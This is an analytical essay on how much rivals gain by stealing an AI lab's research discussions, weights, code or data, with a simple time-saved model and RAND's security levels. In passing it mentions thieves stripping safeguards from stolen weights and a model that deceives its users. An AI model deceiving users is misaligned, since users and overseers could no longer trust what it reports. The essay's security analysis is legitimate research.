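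Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's paper reports that a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba solved 72.6 per cent of the competition problems after training on examples made with R1. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning solved only 47.0 per cent. The distilled model could learn patterns of reasoning that would have been hard to discover by trial and error.

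Toner cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. She explains that distillation mostly supplies training data and lets a developer speed up or skip some stages, but cannot copy an entire model. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely.

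The US government takes a more serious view. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same defence. Both sides have a point, since American companies routinely distil their own models but forbid competitors to distil them. Accounts differ on how much the Chinese companies gained. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor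 among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

Distillation might help explain why Kimi K3 did so much better at coding than at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes. Safeguards on the public versions of American companies' models block much hacking work, so there are fewer useful answers to copy. Moonshot may also have cared more about coding, which customers pay for.

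A rival that distills a stronger model has to wait until that model is available. Stolen discussions can help before then, and can explain why a method works, which a model's answers rarely do. But a stolen secret that mainly improves training data helps a rival less if it is already distilling.

### When documents or staff reached a competitor

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied many confidential files in 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner. Much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips and the systems that link them. Prosecutors said Ding had meanwhile started a company in China and told investors it could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. They did not have to prove that the company succeeded, and no known product or model resulted from the theft.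 A small start-up could hardly have built a network of thousands of chips from documents alone.

Elon Musk's company xAI has accused OpenAI, a much stronger competitor, of stealing its secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models. The next month it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to get source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had obtained or used the secrets. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

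We can't tell from either case how much a competent AI developer would gain from stolen material. Ding's company was probably too weak to use the files he took, and xAI's complaint did not show that OpenAI had xAI's files. Courts mainly examine what someone took, and a company that benefited would have strong reason to hide it. CXMT, the Chinese chipmaker that got Samsung's process, is a much clearer example of a recipient that gained, but it also got the engineers.

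### Missing knowledge or missing chips

Stealing discussions can shorten only the part of a rival's lag that comes from missing knowledge. A simple calculation might separate that part from the rest. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it has about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as much as a rival half a year behind. If the rival trains with half as much physical compute as the leader, the shortage of physical compute accounts for about 60 per cent of the lag (log 2 ÷ log 3.2), and worse methods and data account for the rest. If it trains with a third as much, the shortage accounts for nearly all of the lag.

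Estimates of training compute make it hard to argue that Moonshot was held back mainly by not knowing how to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148.2 to 150.0. If algorithms become 2.8 to 6 times more efficient each year, they would have become only 1.6 to 2.3 times more efficient in that time, which is too little to explain the 11-fold difference. Moonshot may have had better methods than OpenAI, distillation and preparation for the tests may have raised its score, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be far too high.

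Chips alone, however, evidently do not close the gap. Amazon is one of the world's largest operators of data centres, yet its best open-weight model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Google also has enormous computing power, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored just short of the top in October 2026, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and that this was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. These companies may lack some of the leaders' knowledge, but they may also have different priorities or be slower to make decisions.

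Chinese developers complain mostly about chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said they cannot get enough of them (Egypt Independent). *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3. A new American rule requires an export licence for US chips going to a foreign data centre that offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Insiders say that if Moonshot loses all access to chips abroad, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to 12 or more.

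The two shortages are also connected, because a company with few chips can run fewer experiments and so gets fewer results. Stolen discussions could therefore make up for part of the compute shortage by supplying results that the leader already has.

For the leading Chinese developers, missing knowledge, including knowledge they could get only through costly experiments, might account for a quarter to a half of the lag. If the lag is eight months, that is two to four months. This range is a judgement, and the evidence would also allow a share well outside it. The share is probably higher for an American company with plenty of chips. The new export rule may soon provide a better test. If Chinese developers fall much further behind in 2027 while their access to papers and staff stays the same, chips were probably the main constraint. However, American companies are also getting better at blocking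 distillation, which would make the result harder to interpret.

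## Estimating how many months a theft of discussions saves

Nobody has published a measurement of how much time a rival gains from an AI lab's research discussions. An estimate has to combine how much the rival does not know, how much of that the discussions contain, and how much of it the rival can use before it would have learned it anyway. A simple model does this with four inputs:

- *L* is the rival's lag in algorithms, in months. It is how long the leader took to get from methods like the rival's to the ones it has now.
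- *f* is the share of the useful insight in that gap that the thief captures.
- *a* is the share of the captured insight that the rival can put to work.
- *d* is the number of months the rival needs to do so.

The rival also makes progress of its own during those *d* months, through research, papers, hiring and distillation. If it keeps pace with the leader, it covers *d* of the *L* months without any theft. The theft can only shorten what remains, so

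time saved = f × a × (L − d)

or zero if *d* is as long as *L* or longer.

Suppose a rival is eight months behind in algorithms and copies most of the leader's internal messages. The rival captures 70 per cent of the useful insight, can use 60 per cent of that, and takes two months to do so. The time saved is 0.7 × 0.6 × (8 − 2), or about 2.5 months, which is 31 per cent of the algorithmic lag. All four inputs are illustrative, though the 60 per cent is close to the share of papers that Raff reproduced.

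The value of *f* depends on what the thief took. Copied messages go back months or years, while a microphone picks up only what people say once it is in place, which includes some but not all older results. If a month of recordings captured 20 per cent of the insight in the gap, the rival would save about three weeks.

The formula also assumes that the rival's own discoveries are spread evenly across the ideas it stole and the ideas it missed. If the rival would have found the stolen ideas before the ones it missed anyway, perhaps because they were easier, the theft saves it only 0.7 × 0.6 × 8 − 2, or about 1.4 months.

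### From algorithms to the whole lead

The 2.5 months are months of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, 2.5 months of progress makes them 3^(2.5/12), or about 1.26, times more efficient, so the rival can get the result of a $1 billion training run for about $790 million. If they become six times more efficient each year, the factor is 1.46 and the cost is about $690 million.

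A leader usually has more chips as well as better methods. If it has five times the rival's compute, its advantage in effective compute is 5 × 3^(8/12), or about 10.4-fold. The theft reduces this to about 8.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the theft closes log 1.26 ÷ log 10.4, or about 10 per cent, of the total gap. If progress is sixfold a year, the theft closes about 13 per cent.

The calendar time saved is also shorter than 2.5 months if the rival's stock of chips is growing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that effective compute at the frontier grows more than tenfold a year, with algorithms contributing about threefold. If the rival's effective compute also grows tenfold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.26 every 1.2 months, so the theft brings any given capability forward by only 1.2 months. A rival that cannot get more chips would save the full 2.5 months, because better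 algorithms are its only source of progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, similarly assumes that algorithms account for about half of AI progress.

If missing knowledge accounts for two to four months of the leading Chinese developers' eight-month overall lag, the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2 in that time. By the same conversion, *L* is roughly four to eight months, the time that algorithms improving threefold a year would need to produce this growth alone. With the other inputs unchanged, a theft would bring a Chinese developer's next capability forward by 12 days to five weeks, or 5 to 15 per cent of the eight-month lag.

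Forecasters disagree about how much time a compute advantage is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, which would make five times the compute worth about eight to 17 months. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives America five times China's compute and expects China to be only three to six months behind, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. The time saved by a theft therefore depends on the ratio of compute between the two labs, which can be very different from the ratio between their countries.

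### Three kinds of rival

The table shows the model's results for three hypothetical rivals that each steal the same discussions. The total gap includes compute and is based on an assumed threefold improvement in algorithms each year.

| | Near-equal lab | Skilled lab short of compute | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in algorithms (*L*) | 2 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Share captured (*f*) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
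| Share put to work (*a*) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Delay (*d*) | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
| Compute compared with the leader | Equal | One-fifth | One-hundredth |
| Algorithmic progress saved | 0.6 months | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Share of algorithmic lag closed | 28% | 31% | 7% |
| Share of total gap closed | 28% | 10% | 2% |

The near-equal lab saves the least time, about 17 days, but closes the largest share of the total gap because it already has the chips. A company might therefore lose a larger share of its lead to a nearby competitor than to a foreign lab that saves four times as much time.

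For very close competitors, the time saved depends almost entirely on how quickly they can use what they hear. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are one month behind the leader. Such a company would gain nothing if it needed a month to use an insight, but would save about 13 days, or 42 per cent of its lag, if it needed a week.

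The newcomer has the most to learn but can use little of it. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable project of its own, so the secrets help it little. This is only a scenario, but it matches what happened in the East German industries that were furthest behind. A newcomer would probably do better to start with an open-weight model and published papers.

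The next table changes one input at a time in the original example.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Months saved | Favourable value | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in algorithms (*L*) | 4 months | 0.8 | 12 months | 4.2 |
| Share put to work (*a*) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Share captured (*f*) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Delay (*d*) | 6 months | 0.8 | 0.5 months | 3.2 |

The lag has the largest effect on the months saved. Increasing it by 10 per cent increases the saving by 13 per cent, while the same increase in *f* or *a* increases it by 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent longer delay reduces it by 3 per cent. But a longer lag also means that the leader had a larger lead to lose, so it hardly changes the share lost. That share depends mainly on *f* and *a*, and *a* probably varies more between rivals.

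If several inputs are wrong at once, the errors multiply. With a lag of four months, a delay of three months, *f* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.2, the rival saves less than two days. With a lag of 12 months, a delay of two weeks, and *f* and *a* both at 0.9, it saves more than nine months. The model is therefore more useful for comparing rivals than for predicting the effect of a particular theft.

It also treats insight as coming in equal pieces. In practice a few ideas may hold most of the value, as a few documents did in the Stasi's files. If one idea held half the value of an eight-month gap, a thief who missed that idea could capture at most half, however many meetings they recorded. Two thieves with equally long recordings could therefore get very different results.

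The formula also leaves out the time a rival can lose on abandoned ideas and the value of the leader's plans. It measures only time, so it excludes any money the rival saves on experiments.

### A single theft and continuing access

The benefit of a single theft fades. In the example, the theft saves the rival 2.5 months when it first uses the stolen insights, two months after the theft. The saving falls to 1.7 months at four months after the theft, 0.8 at six and zero at eight, when the rival would have known everything the leader knew on the day of the theft even without stealing it. The secrets may lose their value sooner if another company publishes them, as DeepSeek did with its method for training reasoning models.

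This may be too quick, because a rival that gets ahead of schedule can use its new position to discover things of its own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a model that allows for this. Gan, an economist, divides the progress of a country that is behind in AI into its own research and what reaches it from the leader, which he calls diffusion:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap

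Here *δ* is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month, which Gan sets at 10.6 per cent. A theft that narrows the gap leaves less to diffuse, so the follower then learns more slowly from the leader, which offsets some of its gain. If both countries' own research continues at a steady pace, the benefit shrinks by about 10.6 per cent a month, and half of it is gone after about six and a half months. In the linear version, all of it is gone by month eight.

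A thief with continuing access keeps receiving new insights as the old ones expire. In the example, the rival captures and can use 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, of what the leader learns, and has this working two months after the leader does. The other 58 per cent reaches it after eight months as before. Its average lag is therefore

0.42 × 2 + 0.58 × 8 ≈ 5.5 months

and it stays there for as long as the access lasts. Even a rival that heard everything and could use all of it would remain two months behind, because it would still need that time to rebuild each idea.

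Continuing access should also make the stolen material easier to use. An eavesdropper cannot ask questions as Collins's laser builders did, but over several months one of the leader's engineers may run into the same problem as the rival and ask about it in a meeting. If this raised the share that the rival could use from 60 to 80 per cent, its lag would fall to about 4.6 months.

After the access ends, the lag grows back to eight months over the following months. It could grow longer than that if the rival cut back its own research while it had access, as East German industry seems to have done.

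### When AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* measures the effect of AI on research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. A report from the think tank IFP concludes that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would accelerate AI's capabilities.

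Faster research shortens the time the rival would need to discover the stolen insights itself. If the multiplier rises to 2 at both labs, the rival covers its eight-month lag in four calendar months. If it still needs two months to put stolen insights to work, it saves 0.42 × (4 − 2), or about 0.8 months. At a multiplier of 4, the lag is two months and the theft saves nothing. But AI agents may also rebuild the stolen techniques faster. If the two-month delay halves along with the lag, the theft again saves 31 per cent of the lag. The delay will probably shrink less for insights that the rival has to test in large training runs, because those runs depend more on chips than on coding speed.

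A theft can also close more of the research gap than the calendar time it saves if the leader's research speeds up first. Suppose the leader builds a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast, and the rival would reach the same point eight months later. In those eight months, the leader would do 12 months' worth of research at its old pace. If stolen discussions get the rival there 2.5 months sooner, the leader does only about 8.2 months' worth before the rival arrives. The theft saves the rival 2.5 months on the calendar but removes about 3.8 months' worth of the gap, measured at the leader's old pace.

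The calendar time saved grows only if the theft speeds up the rival's research, for example by revealing a better way to train research agents. A rival whose research became 20 per cent faster could do six months' work in five, and it would keep gaining time until the point when it would have found the method on its own.

These calculations assume that a rival can eventually catch up. RAND has also modelled what it calls decisive economic advantage, in which a leading group of countries uses AI to build up its technology and capital until the others can no longer catch up. In that case, a month saved just before that point could help the rival more than several months saved afterwards.

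### How the model compares with earlier forecasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, as an example of a quantitative approach to the theft of insights. Dean considers the most useful 10 kilobytes of plain text, which may include code, from everything a lab learned in the past month. A lab reaches a given security level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping attackers of the corresponding strength from taking more than one kilobyte of that text.

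Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 English words, which take 11 or 12 minutes to read aloud. One kilobyte takes little more than a minute. Dean compares one kilobyte with the two terabytes a thief would have to copy to steal a model's weights, and says stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth. The ratio between his two figures is about two billion.

Dean's measure can supply a value for *f*, but it does not show how much time the thief saves. If usefulness were proportional to length, a thief who took one kilobyte every month would capture 10 per cent of the insight, and the rival in the example would save about 11 days. But the most useful kilobyte may contain far more than a tenth of the insight. If it described the one change that made the month's best result possible, a lab could lose most of the month's insight while staying within Dean's limit.

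Dean also assumes that spies have continuing access. He estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to its insights in 2024, and that 0.5 per cent of them, or five people, were leaking to China. That is roughly the rate of spying among the most important people in the Manhattan Project. For 2026, he expected about 2,000 employees with access and a rate of 1 per cent, or 20 people. These figures are guesses, and nobody has publicly identified anywhere near that many leakers.

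In *AI 2027*, China constantly steals algorithmic secrets and still remains about six months behind until it steals a model's weights in early 2027. The scenario does not say how far behind China would have been without the secrets, but the model can supply an answer. If a six-month lag already reflects continuing access with the example's values of *f*, *a* and *d*, the lag without theft would be

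(6 − 0.42 × 2) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 8.9 months

so the secrets would be saving China about 2.9 months, or a third of the lag. This is probably too high, because China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in the scenario and some of the six months must come from a lack of chips.

The same problem affects measurements of real lags. If spies are already passing secrets to a rival, the rival's measured lag is shorter than it would be without the spying, so using that lag as *L* understates how many months the theft saves.

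In Gan's model, a follower that begins six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, or 14.9 months if diffusion is half as fast. So if stolen secrets made up half of all diffusion, they would save the follower 2.9 months, or about 19 per cent of that time. This is near the low end of the estimate for atomic espionage, which probably shortened the American lead by 20 to 33 per cent. But the half share is arbitrary, since diffusion also includes papers, hiring and perhaps distillation.

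The six- and 12-month figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and Gan calculated the rate of diffusion from them. The result is sensitive to such judgements. In a simpler version of the model with the same 12-month catch-up time, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion falls from 94 per cent to 58 per cent if the follower starts eight months behind instead of four.

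Aschenbrenner expected a much larger effect. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that stealing algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a tenfold improvement takes about 25 months. With the example's other inputs, a theft could save that much time only for a rival about five years behind. Even a thief who captured everything and could use all of it within two months would have to be more than two years behind to gain that much.

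Aschenbrenner's estimate was consistent with his view that American labs would by default be years ahead, because they had stopped publishing their advances. He also predicted in 2024 that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. When that period ended in mid-2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind. He could answer that the gap is small because the secrets did leak, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can rule this out. But DeepSeek and Moonshot's quick progress on reasoning models suggests that Chinese developers can also keep up without stolen secrets.

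## Which assets of an AI lab most need protection

An AI lab cannot guard everything equally well, because most precautions cost money or slow down its researchers. It has to set priorities among its model weights, research discussions, source code, training data and key staff. The entries in this table are judgements based on what thieves and rivals have managed to use so far.

| Asset | Immediate use | Help with later models | What the thief must supply | Shelf life | Difficulty of protection |
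|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high | Low, unless the model can do AI research | Chips to run the model | Until a free model is as good, often 3–8 months | High, but a lab can keep the file on a few servers |
| Discussions | Low | High for a capable rival | Chips, data, code and engineers | Weeks to years | Very high, because so many people take part |
| Source code | Moderate | High | Chips, data and engineers who can adapt it | Months to years | High, because engineers need it every day |
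| Training data | Moderate | High | Chips and a way to train on it | Often years | High, because suppliers also have copies |
| Key staff | Low at first | Very high | Pay, chips and colleagues | Secrets date quickly, but skill lasts | Very high, because people can resign |

The entry for data reflects a theft in April 2026, when hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Toner told the Senate committee that much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models. Even a developer whose own security was perfect would have lost the data Mercor held for it.

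Source code is more exact than research discussions, and many people at OpenAI could read it. Most of the code was in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

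### The case for protecting weights first

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several things a thief could then do, such as removing the safeguards and using the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, selling it to another state, or publishing it for ideological reasons. Selling access to it would probably not be profitable, because the developer has more chips and could charge less.

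Weights are also easier to confine than ideas. RAND's earlier framework for protecting weights has its own five levels, and from the second level upwards a lab keeps weights only on servers, not on laptops. The large file size also makes weights harder to steal. Dean assumes two terabytes, which a thief could copy within two months only by moving about 390 kilobytes every second unnoticed. A lab can therefore make the theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves its data centres. Such limits protect secrets far less, because one kilobyte would take only about three thousandths of a second to copy at the same rate.

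Labs have not confined weights this tightly. Dean assumed that in late 2024 about 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with the weights in their daily research. Most of the security professionals he cites expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030.

Banerjee argues that stolen weights would show a thief the model's architecture but little else about how to build the next model, unless the lab had trained the model on its internal documents or the model kept learning while in use. In either case, the thief could ask the model about the lab's methods. This exception may become more important, because learning a lab's code and past results makes an agent more useful to the lab's researchers, and also to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs to control which insights they use as training data, and list this among their cheaper measures.

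They also warn that internal AI tools can show employees things they don't have permission to see. AsiaOne reports that, according to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to find documentation about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Whatever his purpose was, an assistant that searches the whole company lets an insider find information with much less reading.

Stolen weights are also becoming more useful for developing later models, because some models can now do AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. A rival eight months behind in algorithms could use it to cover those eight months in 1.6 months (8 ÷ 5), saving 6.4. In the earlier example, the same rival saved about 2.5 months by stealing messages. A stolen model would save as much if it made the rival's research about 1.45 times as fast (8 ÷ 5.5). Only the improvement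 over the rival's existing agents counts, and the rival would need enough chips to run both the stolen model and its experiments.

Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, expects protecting weights to become less important. He compares it to failed attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and music copying. The speed of open-weight developers supports him on models already on sale, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that a free one will match within months. The comparison works less well for a model that its developer considers too valuable or too dangerous to release.

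### The case for protecting insights first

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that labs need to secure their algorithmic secrets years before they need the same security for weights. Labs discover methods well before they train the models that depend on them, so a lab that tightens its security only when it has a very powerful model may already have lost the methods behind it. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not help China much. He was probably right, because GPT-4 is long out of date, but the reasoning methods OpenAI was developing at the time went into o1 and its successors.

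But he also wrote that he most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights. OpenAI's agents are not that good yet, but as they improve, his argument becomes a stronger reason to protect weights.

Aschenbrenner thought a determined lab could keep its secrets. Probably only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, even if more need to know the basic idea. In Dean's forecast, the leading company cuts the number of people with broad access tenfold during 2027, to about 200, and then to 100, partly because AI has taken over much of the research.

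Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their advantage even though employees could give it away in an hour's conversation. Such firms can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack this option because they have their headquarters in California, which generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Toner adds that state employment law may also discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff closely.

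### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The table gives their rough description of each attacker and the main way a lab at that level would separate its secrets.

| Level | Attacker | How the lab separates its secrets | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | It doesn't, beyond ordinary passwords and encryption | Minimal |
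| 2 | One professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Codenamed compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement | Noticeable |
| 4 | A state agency with about 100 people, $10 million and a year | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Severe |
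| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Security comes before convenience, even in an emergency |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Under the framework, levels 1 to 4 should probably stop the attackers they are designed for, but for level 5 this is only a plausible claim.

Compartmentalization means dividing secrets so that each person sees only what they need. It is central because a lab's insights are spread across code, messages, slides and people's heads, and cannot be gathered in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them taken from earlier work on weights, but some of those 38 are much more serious for insights. For example, overhearing a conversation can be enough to steal an idea, while it is at most a small step towards stealing weights.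 Even if a lab cannot block every attack, compartmentalization can limit how much each one reveals.

In one imaginary example, a company's training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on data, wants to know how the saving depends on the mix of training text. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. She applies through an administrative office, and staff carry the answer to her by hand under a two-person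 rule.

Chen gets an answer each time, but the story ends before she asks a follow-up question. Collins found that people who copied a laser usually learned to make it work by trying, failing and asking again. The person writing Chen's summary may leave out what matters most to her, because neither knows enough about the other's work to notice the omission. A very strict lab would therefore put its own researchers in much the same position as an eavesdropper.

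Levels 4 and 5 would restrict researchers both at work and in their private lives. At level 4, guards could search researchers on their way out, and no one could bring outside devices into secure areas. Researchers could use AI coding assistants only if these ran on the lab's own systems. They would also need permission for foreign travel and have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. At level 5, remote work on insights would end, and some staff might have to live on site. Only people with security clearance from a single country could see the most sensitive work. Leading American labs employ many foreign researchers, so they could lose some of the people whose ideas they want to protect.

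Compartments offer less protection when executives meet to compare projects and decide how many chips each one gets. Level 4 requires soundproofed rooms for discussing the most sensitive insights, and a lab could build a few such rooms without adopting the rest of the level.

### What the experts agreed and disagreed on

The twenty experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalizing them. They also agreed that the main danger comes from people, including insiders, recruited staff and employees who say too much at a conference. They rated several ways of stealing insights as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts disagreed little about levels 1 and 2.

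Experts disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as shielded rooms. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought it essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the cost. The most controversial measures were those that would seriously slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strong security required such a slowdown, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth it.

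How much compartmentalization would slow a lab down depends partly on how research works, and only one of the twenty panelists listed AI research as an area of expertise. The panel's views on how secrets leak therefore deserve more weight than any guess it makes about the slowdown.

### What secrecy costs the lab

The Manhattan Project had a similar dispute. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had campaigned in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission research out of journals, complained that Groves's rules slowed the work by keeping scientists from learning each other's results. Robert Oppenheimer secured more freedom at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss the whole problem at a weekly colloquium.

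Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later described technicians there who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. Once Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they started inventing better methods and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman had also taken charge of the group and reorganised its work, so learning the purpose may not account for all of the ninefold increase in speed.

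Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workers at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant did not know that water slows neutrons and so reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. They handled uranium solutions in ways that risked an accident until Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics. But the openness at Los Alamos presumably helped Fuchs to learn as much as he did. In the Soviet project, Kurchatov's secrecy led his scientists to repeat work that spies had already sent him.

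OpenAI developed o1 under a system it called tenting. Only staff with clearance for the project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team, according to SiliconANGLE (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. People had access to either everything or nothing, which made it harder for teams to work together, and the company later loosened the rules. DeepSeek still caught up within months, but OpenAI had announced the general method itself, so this does not mean that information leaked from the project.

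Security also takes engineers away from other work. One person told AsiaOne's source that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Aschenbrenner accepted that security might slow a lab down by 10 per cent, but argued that America would do better to keep its lead at 90 per cent of its speed than to have every advance stolen at once. A thief who hears only discussions gets less than that. In the earlier example, continuing access to a lab's messages shortened an eight-month lead by about 2.5 months. A lab that slows down by 10 per cent loses about 0.1 months of its lead every month to a rival that does not slow down. If security measures stopped the leak completely, the slowdown would lose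 more of the lead than they saved after 25 months. If they stopped half of the leak, that would happen after about 12 months. Against a near-equal competitor that gains only 17 days from the leak, it would happen in less than six months even if the measures worked perfectly.

This supports Aschenbrenner's point that companies have too little reason to protect secrets from foreign states, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to domestic rivals. Rivals that learn a lot from the leader's papers and products would slow down too, so secrecy would set the leader back less than these figures suggest. The 10 per cent slowdown is only an example, because nobody seems to have measured how much compartmentalising information slows an AI lab. At 20 per cent, the benefits would run out in half the time.

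### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a lab's models are safe. Toner thinks this conflict is smaller than it looks. She wants governments and the public to know how models perform in tests of dangerous abilities, what goals developers train them to pursue, why developers think their precautions are adequate, and how far AI has automated their research. Little of this overlaps with the trade secrets a rival would want, such as architectures and training recipes. She adds that spies inside the company already put sensitive information at risk, so the added risk of sharing it with a government or an auditor depends on how securely the recipient keeps it.

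Toner's argument works well for test results and training goals but less well for automated research, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's published assessment suggest. METR had access to material withheld from the public, as Toner recommends, but everyone else had to rely on METR's judgement. Readers also cannot tell which cuts protected a real secret and which merely suited the company.

A safety researcher inside a lab who is investigating why a model deceives its users may need to know which data and rewards the lab used to train it, and compartmentalization could hide that information. Safety methods are also more useful when other developers adopt them, so a lab that keeps them secret loses much of their benefit. But some of these methods can also improve a model's abilities, and a lab might reasonably share those only with researchers it trusts.

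### Why most insights may not be worth protecting

If competitors will soon find an insight anyway, much of the time it stays secret could pass before the lab sets up a compartment for it. Most research ideas also fail, and most of those that work bring small gains. A lab that treated every result as secret would spend most of its security effort protecting results of little use to rivals, and its staff would learn to ignore the secrecy labels.

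A lab may not know in advance which ideas will matter, as happened with learning from human feedback. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe properties of insights that can help a lab decide which to keep secret, though they take no position on the choice. Secrecy makes most sense for an insight that few employees need, that outsiders cannot infer from the product and that rivals would take a long time to discover. Results from very large training runs often fit this description because a rival with fewer chips cannot easily repeat them, and a list of expensive failures may fit it too.

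One of Szilard's successes met all these conditions. Situational Awareness recounts that in the autumn of 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi made measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor, and his colleagues persuaded him not to publish them. German physicists had a misleading measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the lack of Fermi's result affected them, but it was easy to keep secret because it was a single result that few people needed to know.

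A small group could misuse a method that makes it easier to develop a biological weapon even after every major lab had discovered it, so the time until a competitor catches up is the wrong measure for dangerous abilities.

### Priorities by type of rival

Which asset matters most depends on what the thief already has and wants. The table gives priorities for three kinds of rival.

| Rival | Protect most | Protect next | Least useful to this rival |
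|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal lab | Recent results, plans and key staff | Code and post-training data | Weights of models already on sale |
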